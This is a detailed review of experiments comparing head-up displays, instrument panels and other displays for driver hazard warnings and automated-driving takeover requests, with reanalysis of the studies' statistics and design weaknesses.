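In *Impact of AR Head-Up Displays on Driver Performance and Safety*, Song and Liu (2026) tested 34 drivers aged 18 to 30 and 32 aged 65 or over in a simulator built around a Volvo body. Each person drove six 18-kilometre city routes, two with a tablet on the centre console, two with a HUD and two with an augmented-reality HUD, with sound on one route of each pair. Every route had six dangerous events. Four were visible in advance, such as an oncoming car turning left, and two were hidden, such as a pedestrian stepping out. A pulsing hazard symbol appeared 3 seconds before each event, with a beep in the drives with sound.

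These are the average reaction times to the visible events:

| Display | Silent | With a beep |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet on the centre console | 1.32 s | 0.98 s |
| HUD | 1.17 s | 0.77 s |
| Augmented-reality HUD | 0.83 s | 0.67 s |

The ordinary HUD was 0.15 seconds faster than the tablet in silence, or about 3 metres at the 70 km/h speed limit. With a beep it was 0.21 seconds faster, although a sound would be expected to make the display's position matter less. In the silent drives, Song and Liu report a significant advantage only for the augmented-reality HUD, but with the beep both HUDs were significantly faster than the tablet. For the hidden events, drivers took 1.18 seconds with the tablet, 1.03 with the HUD and 0.78 with the augmented-reality HUD, and all three times differed significantly.

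The gain with a beep probably arose because even the ordinary HUD placed its warning symbols in line with the hazard. The beep alerted drivers, and the symbol then showed them where to look. A symbol of hands on a steering wheel does not show this, so the result applies better to takeover requests that indicate the hazard's location than to generic ones.

Several other features of the experiment favour the head-up displays. The tablet sat on the centre console, much farther from the road view than an instrument panel. The HUD image appeared on a glass pane 87 centimetres square. Drivers needed the displays for navigation, so they had reason to look at them often. Each driver also received 36 warnings and must soon have come to expect them.

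Sound helped older drivers most, cutting their reaction time by 0.37 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for younger drivers. However, Lundqvist and Eriksson, whom Zhu and colleagues cite, found that older drivers did best with a simple visual warning.

Drivers kept a steadier speed with the augmented-reality HUD than with either other display. Song and Liu also report that older drivers held their lane least steadily with the tablet. But they give a p value below 0.001 for lane position, while their test statistic, F(2,120) = 1.78, corresponds to about 0.17. The steadiness figures cover whole drives with navigation, so they don't measure how well people steered or braked after a warning.

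Mosalikanti, Bandi and Kim (2019), in *Evaluation of Different ADAS Features in Vehicle Displays*, tested forward-collision warnings on 16 drivers in a simulator, and again the HUD did better than the head-down display. Text warnings brought higher response rates and lower workload than pictures, although most of the drivers preferred a moving bird's-eye view of the traffic. The result for text is slightly at odds with the advantage Niu and colleagues found for hazard-specific icons, but text can be more specific than a picture. The sample was also very small. Even if every driver uses both displays, an experiment with 16 people can reliably detect only differences of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation. With the 0.7-second standard deviation assumed earlier for the difference between a driver's two takeover times, that is about half a second, several times the gain in Song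 and Liu's experiment. Experiments this small also tend to overstate the differences they do find.

A HUD warning has a less clear advantage over a sound. In 2019, Yang, Shi and colleagues gave 36 simulator drivers either a graphic HUD warning or none, and the group with the HUD did better on collisions and braked and steered sooner. They then divided 48 drivers into groups that received the HUD warning, a sound or both. The HUD group did best on average deceleration, and the group with both did best on speed reduction.

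### Reading a warning and watching the road

A head-down warning can take the driver's eyes off the road just as a hazard approaches. In the 2024 simulator study *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, some drivers got a warning in the speedometer about a broken-down vehicle they could not yet see. Between the warning and the vehicle coming into view, they looked away from the driving for an average of 1.83 seconds in total, compared with 0.43 seconds for drivers who got no warning. They spent almost all of the extra time looking at the speedometer.

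In *Head-Up Displays and Distraction Potential*, a study for the US road safety agency, Russell, Radlbeck and colleagues (2023) tested on real roads whether a HUD reduces these effects. Forty-eight drivers, half of them aged 20 to 35 and half 50 to 65, drove a 2010 Buick LaCrosse with a factory-fitted HUD. They had to look down about 4 degrees to see the HUD, 14 degrees to see a phone mounted on the windscreen and 29 degrees to see the instrument panel. The panel in the illustrative car is only 18 degrees down, so the gap between a HUD and a panel depends on the car and on how researchers measure it.

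On a 20-mile loop, an experimenter in the passenger seat occasionally asked the drivers for their speed or compass direction. While answering, they looked at the display 30% of the time when it was the HUD and 42% when it was the panel or the phone. Their answers took about the same time with every display, between 2.19 and 2.28 seconds. When nobody was asking questions, they looked at the HUD 11% of the time and at the panel 5.8%. Russell and colleagues note that many of the drivers may never have used a HUD before, which could explain why they looked at it more.

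The drivers then moved to a closed test track and followed a pickup truck at 40 mph. The experimenter asked most of them to find the eighth character on their display, and while they were counting, the truck dropped a cardboard box on the road.

| What the driver was doing | Looked up | Braked or swerved | Average reaction time of those who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just driving | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 1.71 s |
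| Reading the HUD | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2.03 s |
| Reading the instrument panel | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 2.20 s |
| Reading the phone | 8 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2.02 s |

Drivers reading the HUD faced almost straight at the box, but most did not react to it. The average reaction times exclude drivers who did not react, so Russell and colleagues also ran a survival analysis, which counts those drivers as not having reacted by the end of the trial. It showed no significant difference between the displays, but the drivers with nothing to read reacted significantly more readily.

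The groups are too small to rule out a real difference. Five reactions out of 12 are compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 68%. Counting characters is also a deliberately extreme task that holds attention much longer than recognising a symbol does. Still, the test counts against the idea that drivers see the road just because they are reading something in front of it, as do the aircraft experiments on attention tunnelling.

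Results differ for warnings about the car itself. Russell and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Liu and Wen in which drivers responded sooner to an engine-overheating warning on a HUD than on a head-down display. Those drivers only had to notice the message. In a takeover, a HUD may likewise help the driver notice the request sooner without helping them see a broken-down vehicle ahead.

### What carries over to takeovers

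Unlike a driver in manual control, a Level 3 driver may not have hands on the wheel, a foot near the brake or current knowledge of the traffic. Song and Liu's drivers reacted in 0.67 to 1.32 seconds, whereas takeovers in the experiments Zhang and colleagues pooled took 2.72 seconds on average. Much of the difference is the time drivers take to get back to the controls, which a HUD does little to shorten.

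The advantage of HUD warnings over head-down ones should carry over best to Level 3 drivers who are looking ahead when the takeover request comes, because the gaze of a driver looking at a phone is closer to the instrument panel than to the HUD.

The ranking of the senses seems to carry over to takeovers. In *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 takeover studies, drivers generally responded faster to touch signals than to visual ones, particularly during visually demanding non-driving tasks. Combining touch with other signals could speed up their responses further. Zhu and colleagues' ranking is not fully independent of automated driving, because at least six of their 60 articles tested takeovers or other automated driving.

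Findings about display position are harder to apply to Level 3 cars because the rules do not allow a purely visual takeover request. The clearest finding in favour of HUDs, that drivers react faster to a HUD warning than to a head-down one, comes from warnings without sound. Song and Liu's drives with a beep are closer to what the rules require, but their drivers were steering the whole time.

Even if a HUD saved as much time in a takeover as in manual driving, the saving would be harder to detect. Russell and colleagues planned their study around a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds in reaction time. With that spread, a saving of 0.15 seconds is a medium effect (0.5), and an experiment with separate groups needs about 64 drivers per display for the usual 80% chance of detecting it. If takeover times have a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds, the same saving is a small effect (0.21), and the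 experiment needs about 340 drivers per display.

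## A simulator study in which the head-up display did better

In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested takeover requests on a HUD and on a head-down tablet beside the steering wheel. The 29 drivers missed 3 of 116 requests on the HUD and 15 of 116 on the tablet, and they steered more smoothly after a HUD request. The gain in response time is much less certain, because most of it depends on how one counts the missed requests. Some of the HUD's advantage may also come from the driving situations, which do not seem to have been the same for the two displays.

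### The experiment

The study began as a student project at Saarland University. Engel's (2023) planning slides, *Adaptive User Interface Approach for Efficient Transfer of Control*, list eight combinations of two tasks, two displays and two kinds of road. Engel planned to record each driver's gaze for 5 seconds before a request and train a neural network to predict reaction time from it. The published paper has no such network, but it keeps the idea that a car should choose the display to suit the driver.

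The experimenters tested 33 people and dropped four, mostly because of problems with the video. The remaining 29 had an average age of 26.8, and 21 were men. They sat in a real car seat in front of three 55-inch screens while the simulated car drove two routes of about 7 minutes each, one from the countryside into a city and the other from a city into the countryside. The drivers spent half the time typing city names into a tablet and the other half searching it for an L among rotated Ts.

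Occasionally a hazard such as a crash, a police operation or a broken-down car blocked the lane. Seven seconds before the car would have hit it, an icon appeared on one of the displays. The driver pressed a red button on the steering wheel, within reach of the thumb, then drove past the hazard and pressed the button again to hand control back. If the driver did not press the button before the car reached a set point, for example 30 metres from a construction site, the car stopped by itself and the experimenters recorded a missed request.

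The HUD was an image on the middle simulator screen, straight ahead of the driver, so drivers did not have to refocus between it and the road, whereas they would with a real HUD. The head-down display was a second tablet, mounted 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel, that stayed black until a takeover request came. This position is much closer to that of a console screen than that of an instrument panel, so the experiment is weak evidence about instrument panels.

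The drivers also received eight takeover requests in 13.5 minutes, about one every 100 seconds. Gomaa and colleagues acknowledge that people who know a request is coming probably respond faster than they would on a real road.

### Did the requests make a sound?

The warnings in the display experiment probably made no sound, though Gomaa and colleagues never state this outright. For an experiment on time budgets in the same paper, they write that the request came as audio and visual messages, but for the display experiment they mention only an icon. They describe drivers working on their task until a warning appeared, and pressing the button once they noticed it. Engel likewise listed a task, a display and a road for each condition but no sound, though one of his slides notes that requests combining several senses shorten reaction times. Drivers also missed 15 warnings, which would be unlikely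 if each had come with a chime.

Silent requests would not meet UN Regulation 157, and the result would apply only to visual requests given alone, where the display's position ought to matter most.

The HUD also benefited because the head-down screen was far to the side and the drivers kept looking up from their task. Gomaa and colleagues counted every look from the task to the simulator screens or the head-down tablet as an interruption, and separated frequent from infrequent interrupters at 0.3 per second, or one look every 3.3 seconds. The earlier calculation of glances and missed requests put the HUD's largest advantage at about that rate. It used an invented figure, that a driver who glances up spots a head-down request half the time, which would mean noticing about 63% of these requests in time. These drivers answered 87%, so they were considerably better at spotting requests on the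 tablet than the calculation assumed. A dark screen lighting up is fairly conspicuous, and a request would stand out less on a console screen already showing a map.

### Results

| Measure | HUD | Tablet beside the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to press the button, answered requests only | 2,593 ms | 2,779 ms |
| Missed requests | 3 | 15 |
| Similarity of the driven path to an ideal path* | 0.66 | 0.46 |
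| Steering activity* | 0.06 | 0.14 |

\* Statistically significant difference.

Gomaa and colleagues report no significant difference in average response time for the answered requests alone, where the gap was 186 ms. They then gave every missed request a time of 7,000 ms, the full time budget, which widened the gap to 618 ms and made it significant (p = 0.005).

Drivers also rated their workload after each takeover on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with six subscales. Overall workload did not differ between the displays (p = 0.43). Four subscales did:

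| Subscale | HUD compared with tablet |
|---|---|
| Physical demand | 0.68 points lower |
| Time pressure | 0.82 points lower |
| Frustration | 0.87 points lower |
| Performance | 0.88 points higher |

Gomaa and colleagues took the higher performance rating to mean that drivers felt they had done better. But they also write that higher ratings mean more strain, and on the standard form a high performance score means poor performance. If the drivers used the form that way, the last row counts against the HUD. The ambiguity may also be why the overall score shows no effect. Averaged over six subscales, the four differences favour the HUD by about 0.25 points if a high performance score adds to the workload, and by about 0.54 if it lowers the workload.

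The ratings appear to include the missed requests, because the degrees of freedom match all 232 requests. Drivers had good reason to feel frustrated when the car braked to a halt by itself, and this happened five times as often with the tablet, so the subscale scores may partly count the misses a second time.

In a questionnaire at the end, 86% of the drivers preferred the HUD.

### Where the 618 milliseconds come from

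The degrees of freedom in the main test are 1 and 230, which means 232 requests, or eight for each of the 29 drivers. That fits Engel's eight combinations and gives 116 requests per display. The averages are then easy to rebuild:

HUD: (113 × 2,593 + 3 × 7,000) / 116 = 2,707 ms

Tablet: (101 × 2,779 + 15 × 7,000) / 116 = 3,325 ms

The difference is 618 ms, the same as the published figure. Among answered requests alone it is 186 ms, and the missed requests add the other 432 ms, or 70% of the total.

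The size of the gap therefore depends on the time one assigns to a miss. Each extra second adds about 103 ms.

| Time assigned to a miss | HUD average | Tablet average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses left out | 2,593 ms | 2,779 ms | 186 ms |
| 3,400 ms | 2,614 ms | 2,859 ms | 245 ms |
| 5,000 ms | 2,655 ms | 3,066 ms | 411 ms |
| 7,000 ms | 2,707 ms | 3,325 ms | 618 ms |
| 10,000 ms | 2,785 ms | 3,713 ms | 928 ms |

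No row is the correct one. A driver who never looked up might have taken 10 seconds or more if the car had not stopped itself. But the drivers probably never had the full 7 seconds to press the button. If the car always stopped 30 metres before the hazard, a driver in the city at 30 km/h had only 3.4 seconds, because the car needs 3.6 seconds to cover those 30 metres. At 70 km/h the limit would have been about 5.5 seconds. Gomaa and colleagues give the 30 metres only as an example, so the real limits may have varied, but a driver who would have pressed the button after 3.6 seconds in the city could have been recorded as taking 7 seconds.

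The two results are better considered separately. The 186 ms gap among the answered requests is well within the noise. The published comparison between city and countryside covers the same 214 answered requests, and its 95% interval extends about 320 ms either side of the estimate. The display comparison splits these requests almost as evenly, so its interval should be about as wide, running from the tablet being 140 ms faster to the HUD being 510 ms faster. That range includes both no difference and the saving of roughly 0.1 s expected from the shorter eye movement to the HUD.

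The misses are the stronger result. If the display made no difference and the 18 misses were independent, a split as uneven as 15 to 3 would occur less than 1% of the time. But misses probably cluster in certain people. Each driver had four requests on the tablet, and Gomaa and colleagues do not report how many drivers missed at least one. From what they do report, as few as four people could account for all 15 tablet misses.

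A survival analysis like the one Russell and colleagues ran on their cardboard-box test would have handled the misses without inventing a time for them.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* pooled 51 studies in a regression, where HUDs were associated with 14.8% shorter takeover times. In the experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, the HUD's advantage is 6.7% among answered requests and 18.6% when misses are counted as 7 seconds. These results agree only loosely, and because the regression compares different studies, other differences between them can affect its estimate. In the same review, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more variation in lane position and moderately more crashes.

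### What the button measures

Drivers can press a thumb button before they are ready to steer. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes how soon drivers press the mode button, look back at the road, and consciously take control. Of these times, Gomaa and colleagues report only the button press. They also use it as their measure of takeover quality, and list path and steering separately as driving performance. The 186 ms or 618 ms is therefore a reduction in the time drivers took to acknowledge the request, and it is unclear how much sooner, if at all, they were ready to steer.

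### Two groups of drivers

Gomaa and colleagues also grouped the 29 drivers by where they looked. For each driver they computed 20 numbers: how long and how often the driver looked at the road, the HUD, the head-down tablet and the task, and how often their gaze moved from each of these to each of the others. A standard clustering method then split the drivers into two groups.

| | Group 1 (14 drivers) | Group 2 (15 drivers) |
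|---|---|---|
| Average time, HUD | 2,748 ms | 2,446 ms |
| Average time, tablet | 2,750 ms | 2,812 ms |
| Missed on the HUD | 1 of 56 | 2 of 60 |
| Missed on the tablet | 3 of 56 | 12 of 60 |

Group 1 responded equally fast with both displays. Group 2 responded 366 ms faster with the HUD and missed a fifth of the requests on the tablet. If missed requests are counted as 7-second responses, the difference between displays is over a second and significant for Group 2, but not significant for Group 1.

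The paper describes Group 2 as slower overall by 223 ms, but that difference comes entirely from missed requests. Among answered requests, Group 2 was about 140 ms faster than Group 1.

The paper contradicts itself about what kind of drivers were in Group 2. In the results section, Group 1's looks at the road lasted 1,241 ms longer on average than Group 2's, and its looks at the task were 1,316 ms shorter, so Group 2 should be the drivers absorbed in their task. The discussion instead describes Group 2 as the drivers who spent a long time watching the road and Group 1 as those absorbed in the task.

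There is some support for each version. Group 1 completed 6.68 more tasks on average, with fewer errors, which fits the discussion. But Group 2 looked at the road more often, so its members may have been quick glancers. If the results section is right, the overall average of 1,129 ms per look at the road breaks down into roughly 1.8 seconds for Group 1 and 0.5 seconds for Group 2. A HUD should help drivers who keep glancing up for half a second the most, because the request appears where they look. If the discussion is right, Group 2 was watching the road with the HUD directly in front of them and the tablet far to the side, so a HUD advantage would be expected in that case too.

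Both readings could explain the pattern, but a car designer needs to know which is true to act on it. A car that moves its requests to the HUD whenever the driver watches the road would use the HUD for the wrong drivers if Group 2 were the ones absorbed in the task.

The groups are not very distinct. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises with separation, was 0.22. The gaze data came from an ordinary 640 by 480 pixel camera, and since the HUD image lay in the middle of the road scene, it must have been hard to tell a look at the HUD from a look at the road behind it. Gomaa and colleagues also divided the same drivers by how engaged they were in the task and by how often they interrupted it, but neither division gave a significant difference in reaction time.

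### Did each display face the same hazards?

The experiment probably did not vary which display drivers had in each scenario, and I consider this its most serious weakness. One of the paper's side analyses compares two crashes, one in the city and one in the countryside, both with the request on the HUD. Its degrees of freedom are 1 and 56, which means 58 responses, or two from each of the 29 drivers. Every driver therefore had both crashes with the HUD, and nobody had either with the tablet.

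Gomaa and colleagues come close to acknowledging this. They write that the scenarios could have slightly influenced the results, and suggest that a future experiment use separate groups of drivers to test both displays in the same scenarios. They alternated which route drivers started with, which evens out practice effects but doesn't correct for a hazard that appeared with only one display. If they fixed the display for the other events as well, the experiment compares four events on the HUD with four different events on the tablet.

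Differences between events could strongly affect the comparison of displays. Drivers took 1,583 ms longer to respond to the countryside crash than to the city one, with the same display and the same kind of hazard. Some of this is due to the road, since drivers were on average 490 ms slower in the countryside, and some may be due to the task, since typing was 311 ms slower than searching. These effects cancel out in the comparison because each display had an equal share of both roads and both tasks, but almost 0.8 seconds of the difference is specific to the two crashes. If events differ for reasons other than road and task with a standard deviation of only half a second, the average response times for two sets of four events would typically differ by about 0.35 seconds even if the displays were equally good. This is nearly twice the gap among answered requests and more than half of the 618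 ms.

The same problem affects the misses. A request that came at an awkward bend, or in a city street where the car braked early, would produce more misses on whichever display showed it. Such events would have to be split very unevenly between two equally good displays to produce 15 misses against 3, but the published results don't rule that out.

### Repeated trials

The main tests also treat the 232 requests as if they came from 232 different people. Because 29 drivers each used both displays, a test that accounted for repeated measurements from the same driver would have 28 degrees of freedom for error, but Gomaa and colleagues' tests have 230. In their time-budget experiment, which had 37 drivers, they report the expected 36.

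The mistake can make the test comparing the displays either too strict or too lenient. Some drivers are always quick and others always slow, and ignoring this adds noise that makes a real difference harder to detect. But if the display matters a lot to a few drivers and hardly at all to the rest, those few can produce the whole gap, and the test then overstates the evidence for a difference. The gaze groups suggest something like this second case.

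Treating each driver's eight responses as independent makes the evidence for differences between groups of drivers look stronger than it is. The difference in reaction time between the two gaze groups has an F value of 4.1 and a p value of 0.04. If differences between drivers accounted for a fifth of the variance in response times, each driver's eight responses would carry only as much information as about 3.3 independent ones. The F value would then drop to around 1.7, well short of significance.

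### Steering after the takeover

The largest effects in the experiment are on driving quality. The difference in path is about 0.6 standard deviations and the difference in steering activity about 0.5, compared with 0.37 for the 618 ms gap.

Both measures cover only the 214 takeovers that drivers completed, as the degrees of freedom confirm. This excludes 15 of the worst cases with the tablet but only 3 with the HUD, which should, if anything, favor the tablet, so the missing cases cannot explain why the HUD did better.

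It is less clear what the measures capture. The path score is a correlation between the car's sideways position and that of an ideal manoeuvre, so it depends on the path's shape and timing but not its size. If the ideal path moves 3 metres to the left and then back, a driver who moves only 1 metre with the same timing gets a perfect correlation of 1 but hits the obstacle. A driver who makes a flawless manoeuvre a second late gets a lower score. Part of the HUD's better score may therefore reflect drivers' faster responses rather than a separate benefit.

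The steering measure is the average rate of change of the steering wheel's position. Taken literally, this depends only on where the wheel starts and ends, because equal left and right turns cancel out. It reflects smoothness only if the calculation ignored the direction of the turns, and Gomaa and colleagues do not say whether it did.

The takeover events may also have affected the comparison. They included a roundabout and a chicane, which require a lot of steering from any driver. Gomaa and colleagues suggest that roundabouts explain why steering activity was higher in the city. If the roundabout came with the tablet, the tablet would look worse for that reason alone. The paper does not list which event went with which display.

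### City and countryside

Gomaa and colleagues call the city low-complexity and the countryside high-complexity because speed limits averaged 30 km/h in the city and 70 km/h in the countryside. In the city, drivers responded 752 ms faster with the HUD (95% interval 169 to 1,335 ms), counting misses as 7 seconds. There was no significant gain in the countryside.

The countryside figure is inconsistent with the paper's other results. The paper reports a difference of −420 ms, with an interval from −1,003 to 163 and a p value of 0.04, which is impossible for an interval that includes zero. The text also mentions slightly longer reaction times with the HUD in the countryside. But each display had the same number of requests on each type of road, so the city and countryside gaps must average 618 ms, the overall gap. With a city gap of 752 ms, the average would be 166 ms if the HUD was 420 ms slower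 in the countryside, and 586 ms if it was 420 ms faster. To match the overall gap, the HUD would have to be 484 ms faster in the countryside.

That would be a benefit in both places, a little smaller on the faster roads. Even if the published numbers are correct, a significant gain in the city and a non-significant one in the countryside would not by themselves show that the two gains differ.

The emergency stop may account for some of the larger gap in the city. If drivers there had only 3.4 seconds before the car braked, a short delay in noticing the tablet was enough to cause a miss, and each miss counted as 7 seconds. Drivers missed more requests in the city, 11 against 7, even though they were faster there when they answered.

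The slowest condition in the experiment was typing on the HUD in the countryside (3,421 ms), and the fastest was searching on the HUD in the city (1,986 ms).

### What Gomaa and colleagues recommend

In the abstract, Gomaa and colleagues suggest HUDs with longer time budgets for non-hazardous takeovers in high-complexity environments, and head-down displays with shorter budgets for hazardous events in low-complexity ones. This advice is more complicated than their results, and some of it contradicts them. All the events in the display experiment were hazardous, and the HUD had its significant advantage in the low-complexity city.

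The discussion first proposes the HUD as the default because drivers responded faster and missed fewer requests with it, which fits the data. A few paragraphs later, it proposes the head-down display as the default "for faster reaction", with a switch to the HUD if the driver is watching the road or driving badly. The reasoning seems to be that the HUD mainly improves steering, so a car should use it when there is time to spare and use the head-down display when time is short. The experiment gives little support for using the head-down display when time is short, since the head-down tablet was slower on average. The paper mentions slightly faster responses with the tablet in the countryside, but reports no significant advantage there.

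Part of the confusion comes from the word "complexity", which has opposite meanings in the paper's two experiments. In the time-budget experiment, the speed limit was 70 km/h everywhere and the city had heavy traffic, so the city was the high-complexity environment and the countryside the low-complexity one. If the abstract uses the word in this sense, its advice to use HUDs in complex environments refers to the city, which matches the display results. But in the introduction, Gomaa and colleagues recommend the HUD for "high-complexity high-speed environments", which can only mean the countryside roads of the display experiment, where they found no significant gain.

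The paper has no data on whether the better display depends on how dangerous the situation is, because no driver in either experiment had a non-hazardous request on a head-down display. The time-budget experiment had no hazards, since the car stopped driving itself when the countdown ran out, but it always showed the countdown on the simulator screen and played a sound. It gave 37 drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice, and on average they pressed the button after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds respectively.

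## Simulator studies that found no difference in takeover time

Two simulator studies compared a HUD with an instrument panel and found no significant difference in takeover time, but the first is much stronger evidence that any difference is small. Its drivers took over in 2.67 seconds with the HUD and 2.69 seconds with the panel, and the times were consistent enough to rule out a gap much larger than a tenth or two of a second. In the second study, response times varied so widely that the HUD could have been more than a second faster without the researchers detecting it.

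### The same icon in two places

In *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers’ takeover performance*, Shi, Chai and colleagues (2024) tested 30 students aged 19 to 23 with one to three years of driving experience. The simulated car drove itself at 90 km/h in the middle lane of a straight three-lane motorway while each student played Tetris on a phone. After 2 to 3 minutes, the car issued a takeover request, 7 seconds before it would have hit a broken-down vehicle.

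The student could always brake but could not always change lane, because lines of cars were coming up from behind at 130 km/h in both outer lanes. A line that started 50 metres back reached the student's car after about 4.5 seconds, which blocked that lane. A line that started 160 metres back took 14.4 seconds, which left time to pull out ahead of it. One outer lane was free in half the takeovers, and in the rest both were blocked, so the student had to brake.

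An iPad behind the steering wheel served as the instrument panel, and a projector put the HUD image on the windscreen. Both displays showed the same icons. Half the students got generic requests, which showed two hands on a red steering wheel. The other half got informative requests, which added a green line beside the icon to mark a safe lane or a red line to mark a dangerous one. Red lines on both sides meant the student should brake.

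Shi and colleagues also tested a third display, with strips of lights along the left, right and bottom of a frame, which drivers could see at the edge of their vision. For a generic request, all three strips turned red. For an informative one, the left and right strips turned green or red, like the lines beside the icon.

Every request came with two short beeps, regardless of the display. Each student used all three displays in a balanced order and took over four times with each.

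This is a fairly clean test of display position. The icons, sounds and hazards were the same for the HUD and the panel, and the panel was where a car would have it, whereas Gomaa and colleagues used a tablet off to the side. The HUD was less realistic. The projector probably formed its image on the windscreen instead of a few metres beyond it, so the students may have had to refocus more than they would with a real HUD, though this should matter little at their age.

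### Takeover times and acceleration

Shi and colleagues timed each takeover until the student turned the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, the most common thresholds.

| Measure | Instrument panel | HUD | Light strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.69 s (± 0.06) | 2.67 s (± 0.05) | 2.45 s (± 0.06)* |
| Usefulness rating, −2 to +2 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.46* |
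| Satisfaction rating, −2 to +2 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.34* |

\* Significantly different from both other displays. The ± figures are standard errors.

The times are close to the 2.72-second average across takeover experiments. The students rated the HUD no more useful or satisfying than the panel, and their workload did not differ significantly between the displays.

Takeover quality was measured only by the maximum resultant acceleration between the request and the moment the car passed the broken-down vehicle. This did not differ significantly by display (p = 0.80), but it did differ by type of request, averaging 4.46 m/s² for students who got informative requests and 5.71 m/s² for those who got generic ones. Shi and colleagues report p = 0.02 for the difference between request types, although their F value corresponds to a p value of about 0.03.

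Informative requests also seemed to shorten takeover time, from 2.75 to 2.46 seconds, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). It is larger than the difference between the light strips and the panel, but the evidence for it is weaker because it comes from comparing two groups of 15 people, and some people are quicker than others. Each student used every display, so differences between people had little effect on the display comparison.

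### How large a difference Shi and colleagues could have missed

The standard errors give a first estimate. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be

√(0.06² + 0.05²) = 0.078 s

A study has the usual 80% chance of finding a difference that is about 2.8 standard errors wide, which here is 0.22 seconds.

This is too pessimistic, because the published standard errors include the differences between quick and slow drivers. The test that compared the three displays had an F value of 12.13, which, with about 120 takeovers per display, implies that a single driver's takeover times had a standard deviation of about 0.42 seconds. The standard error of the difference is then 0.42 × √(2/120), or 0.054 seconds. This smaller figure also agrees better with the published p values for the light strips, which are below 0.001.

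On this estimate, the 95% interval for the difference between the displays runs from the HUD being 0.13 seconds faster than the panel to 0.09 seconds slower. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 seconds and slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting one of 0.1 seconds. The estimate assumes that the display affects every driver equally. If the effect varied between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, the difference detectable with an 80% chance would rise back to about 0.22 seconds.

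So Shi and colleagues could easily have missed the reduction of about a tenth of a second that shorter eye movements might bring, but they are unlikely to have missed a large one. The 14.8% reduction from the regression over 51 takeover studies would be 0.40 seconds in their study, well outside the interval.

By the same method, the smallest detectable difference in maximum acceleration is about 0.6 m/s², half the difference between generic and informative requests. A HUD could therefore have made the manoeuvre slightly gentler or rougher without producing a detectable difference.

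Shi and colleagues do not report missed requests or collisions. Thirty students with 12 takeovers each should give 360 takeovers, but the degrees of freedom in the tests imply that about 352 were analyzed. The other eight could be misses, technical failures or something else. Because every request came with beeps, there were probably few misses, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether a HUD prevents them.

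### Why the light strips were faster

Across informative and generic requests, the light strips saved an average of 0.24 seconds compared with the panel and 0.22 seconds compared with the HUD. They saved time only when the request was informative, and with generic requests there was no clear difference between the three displays. If the strips saved nothing with generic requests, they must have saved about 0.45 seconds with informative ones to produce these averages.

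Shi and colleagues attribute this to the beeps. A student who hears a beep and knows it means "take over" does not also need a red steering wheel icon, wherever it appears. A green or red line gives information that the beep cannot, but a student using the panel or the HUD has to look at the icon to see it. Multiple resources theory predicts that the strips would remove this need.

The gaze data fit this. Students spent 0.41% of their time looking at the strips and somewhat more time looking at the road than with the other displays. But the strips also differed from the icons in size and simplicity, so their position at the edge of vision may not be the only reason.

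If this explanation is right, it also accounts for why takeover times did not differ between the panel and the HUD. Drivers have to look directly at either display, so a HUD saves them only the short eye movement from the panel to the road.

### Where the students looked

The students wore eye-tracking glasses, and Shi and colleagues calculated how they divided their gaze over the 7 seconds after each request.

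| Share of time spent looking at | Instrument panel | HUD | Light strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 4.78% | 7.59% | 0.41% |
| The broken-down vehicle | 21.73% | 16.66% | 20.11% |
| The road | 64.09% | 64.27% | 68.40% |

Out of 7 seconds, students looked at the request for 0.53 seconds with the HUD and 0.33 seconds with the panel. They looked at the broken-down vehicle for 1.17 seconds with the HUD and 1.52 seconds with the panel. Both differences were significant.

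The extra time on the HUD came mainly from the generic requests. With informative requests, the students spent about as long looking at the icon on either display.

Shi and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of attention tunnelling and recommend caution with HUDs. The generic requests are the best evidence for this, because a student who keeps looking at a picture of hands on a wheel learns nothing more from it after the first half second. The students also spent less time on the hazard, as one would expect if the image was holding their attention.

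### Does the gaze pattern amount to tunnelling?

The students with the HUD did not show the delay that tunnelling should have caused. Their takeover time was within about a tenth of a second of the time with the panel, and they braked and steered no harder. If they had seen the vehicle a third of a second later, the delay should have appeared in the takeover times, since the experiment could detect much smaller average delays.

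The small size of the effect is also evidence against it. The delay in the 1980 runway experiment was more than 2 seconds. Here the difference was 0.2 seconds of extra looking over a 7-second period, most of which came after the student had started to brake or steer. A student could look at the icon again while changing lanes without delaying anything. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded only total shares of looking time, so their data can't distinguish one long stare from several quick glances.

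A more ordinary explanation for the extra looking is that a glance at a HUD takes very little effort, so people glance at it more often, as drivers of conventional cars do with a head-up speedometer.

The measurements themselves are also less certain than the percentages suggest:

- A gaze tracker records direction, not distance. If the HUD image overlapped the road, a student looking through it at the traffic would count as looking at the request.
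- The vehicle was small. A car 1.8 metres wide covers about 0.6 degrees at 175 metres, which is about the error of a good eye tracker, so early looks at the vehicle are hard to separate from looks at the road around it.
- The tests for the road and for the broken-down vehicle have 624 and 495 degrees of freedom, more than the 360 takeovers in the experiment. The analysis presumably counted several records from the same takeover as separate observations, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

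It is also unclear whether "the road" includes the broken-down vehicle. If it doesn't, the shares of time for the road, vehicle, request and mirrors add up to at least 98% with every display, which leaves almost no time for the phone that every student was looking at when the beeps sounded. If it does, about a fifth of the time is left for the phone and everything else, which is more plausible. In that case, students with the HUD watched the road, including the vehicle, for exactly as long as students with the panel, and differed only in which part of it they looked at.

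These results do not rule out tunnelling with HUDs in general, because the aviation evidence for it involves unexpected events. Every student met the same broken-down vehicle in the same lane 12 times, plus practice runs, so after the first few requests they knew what to expect.

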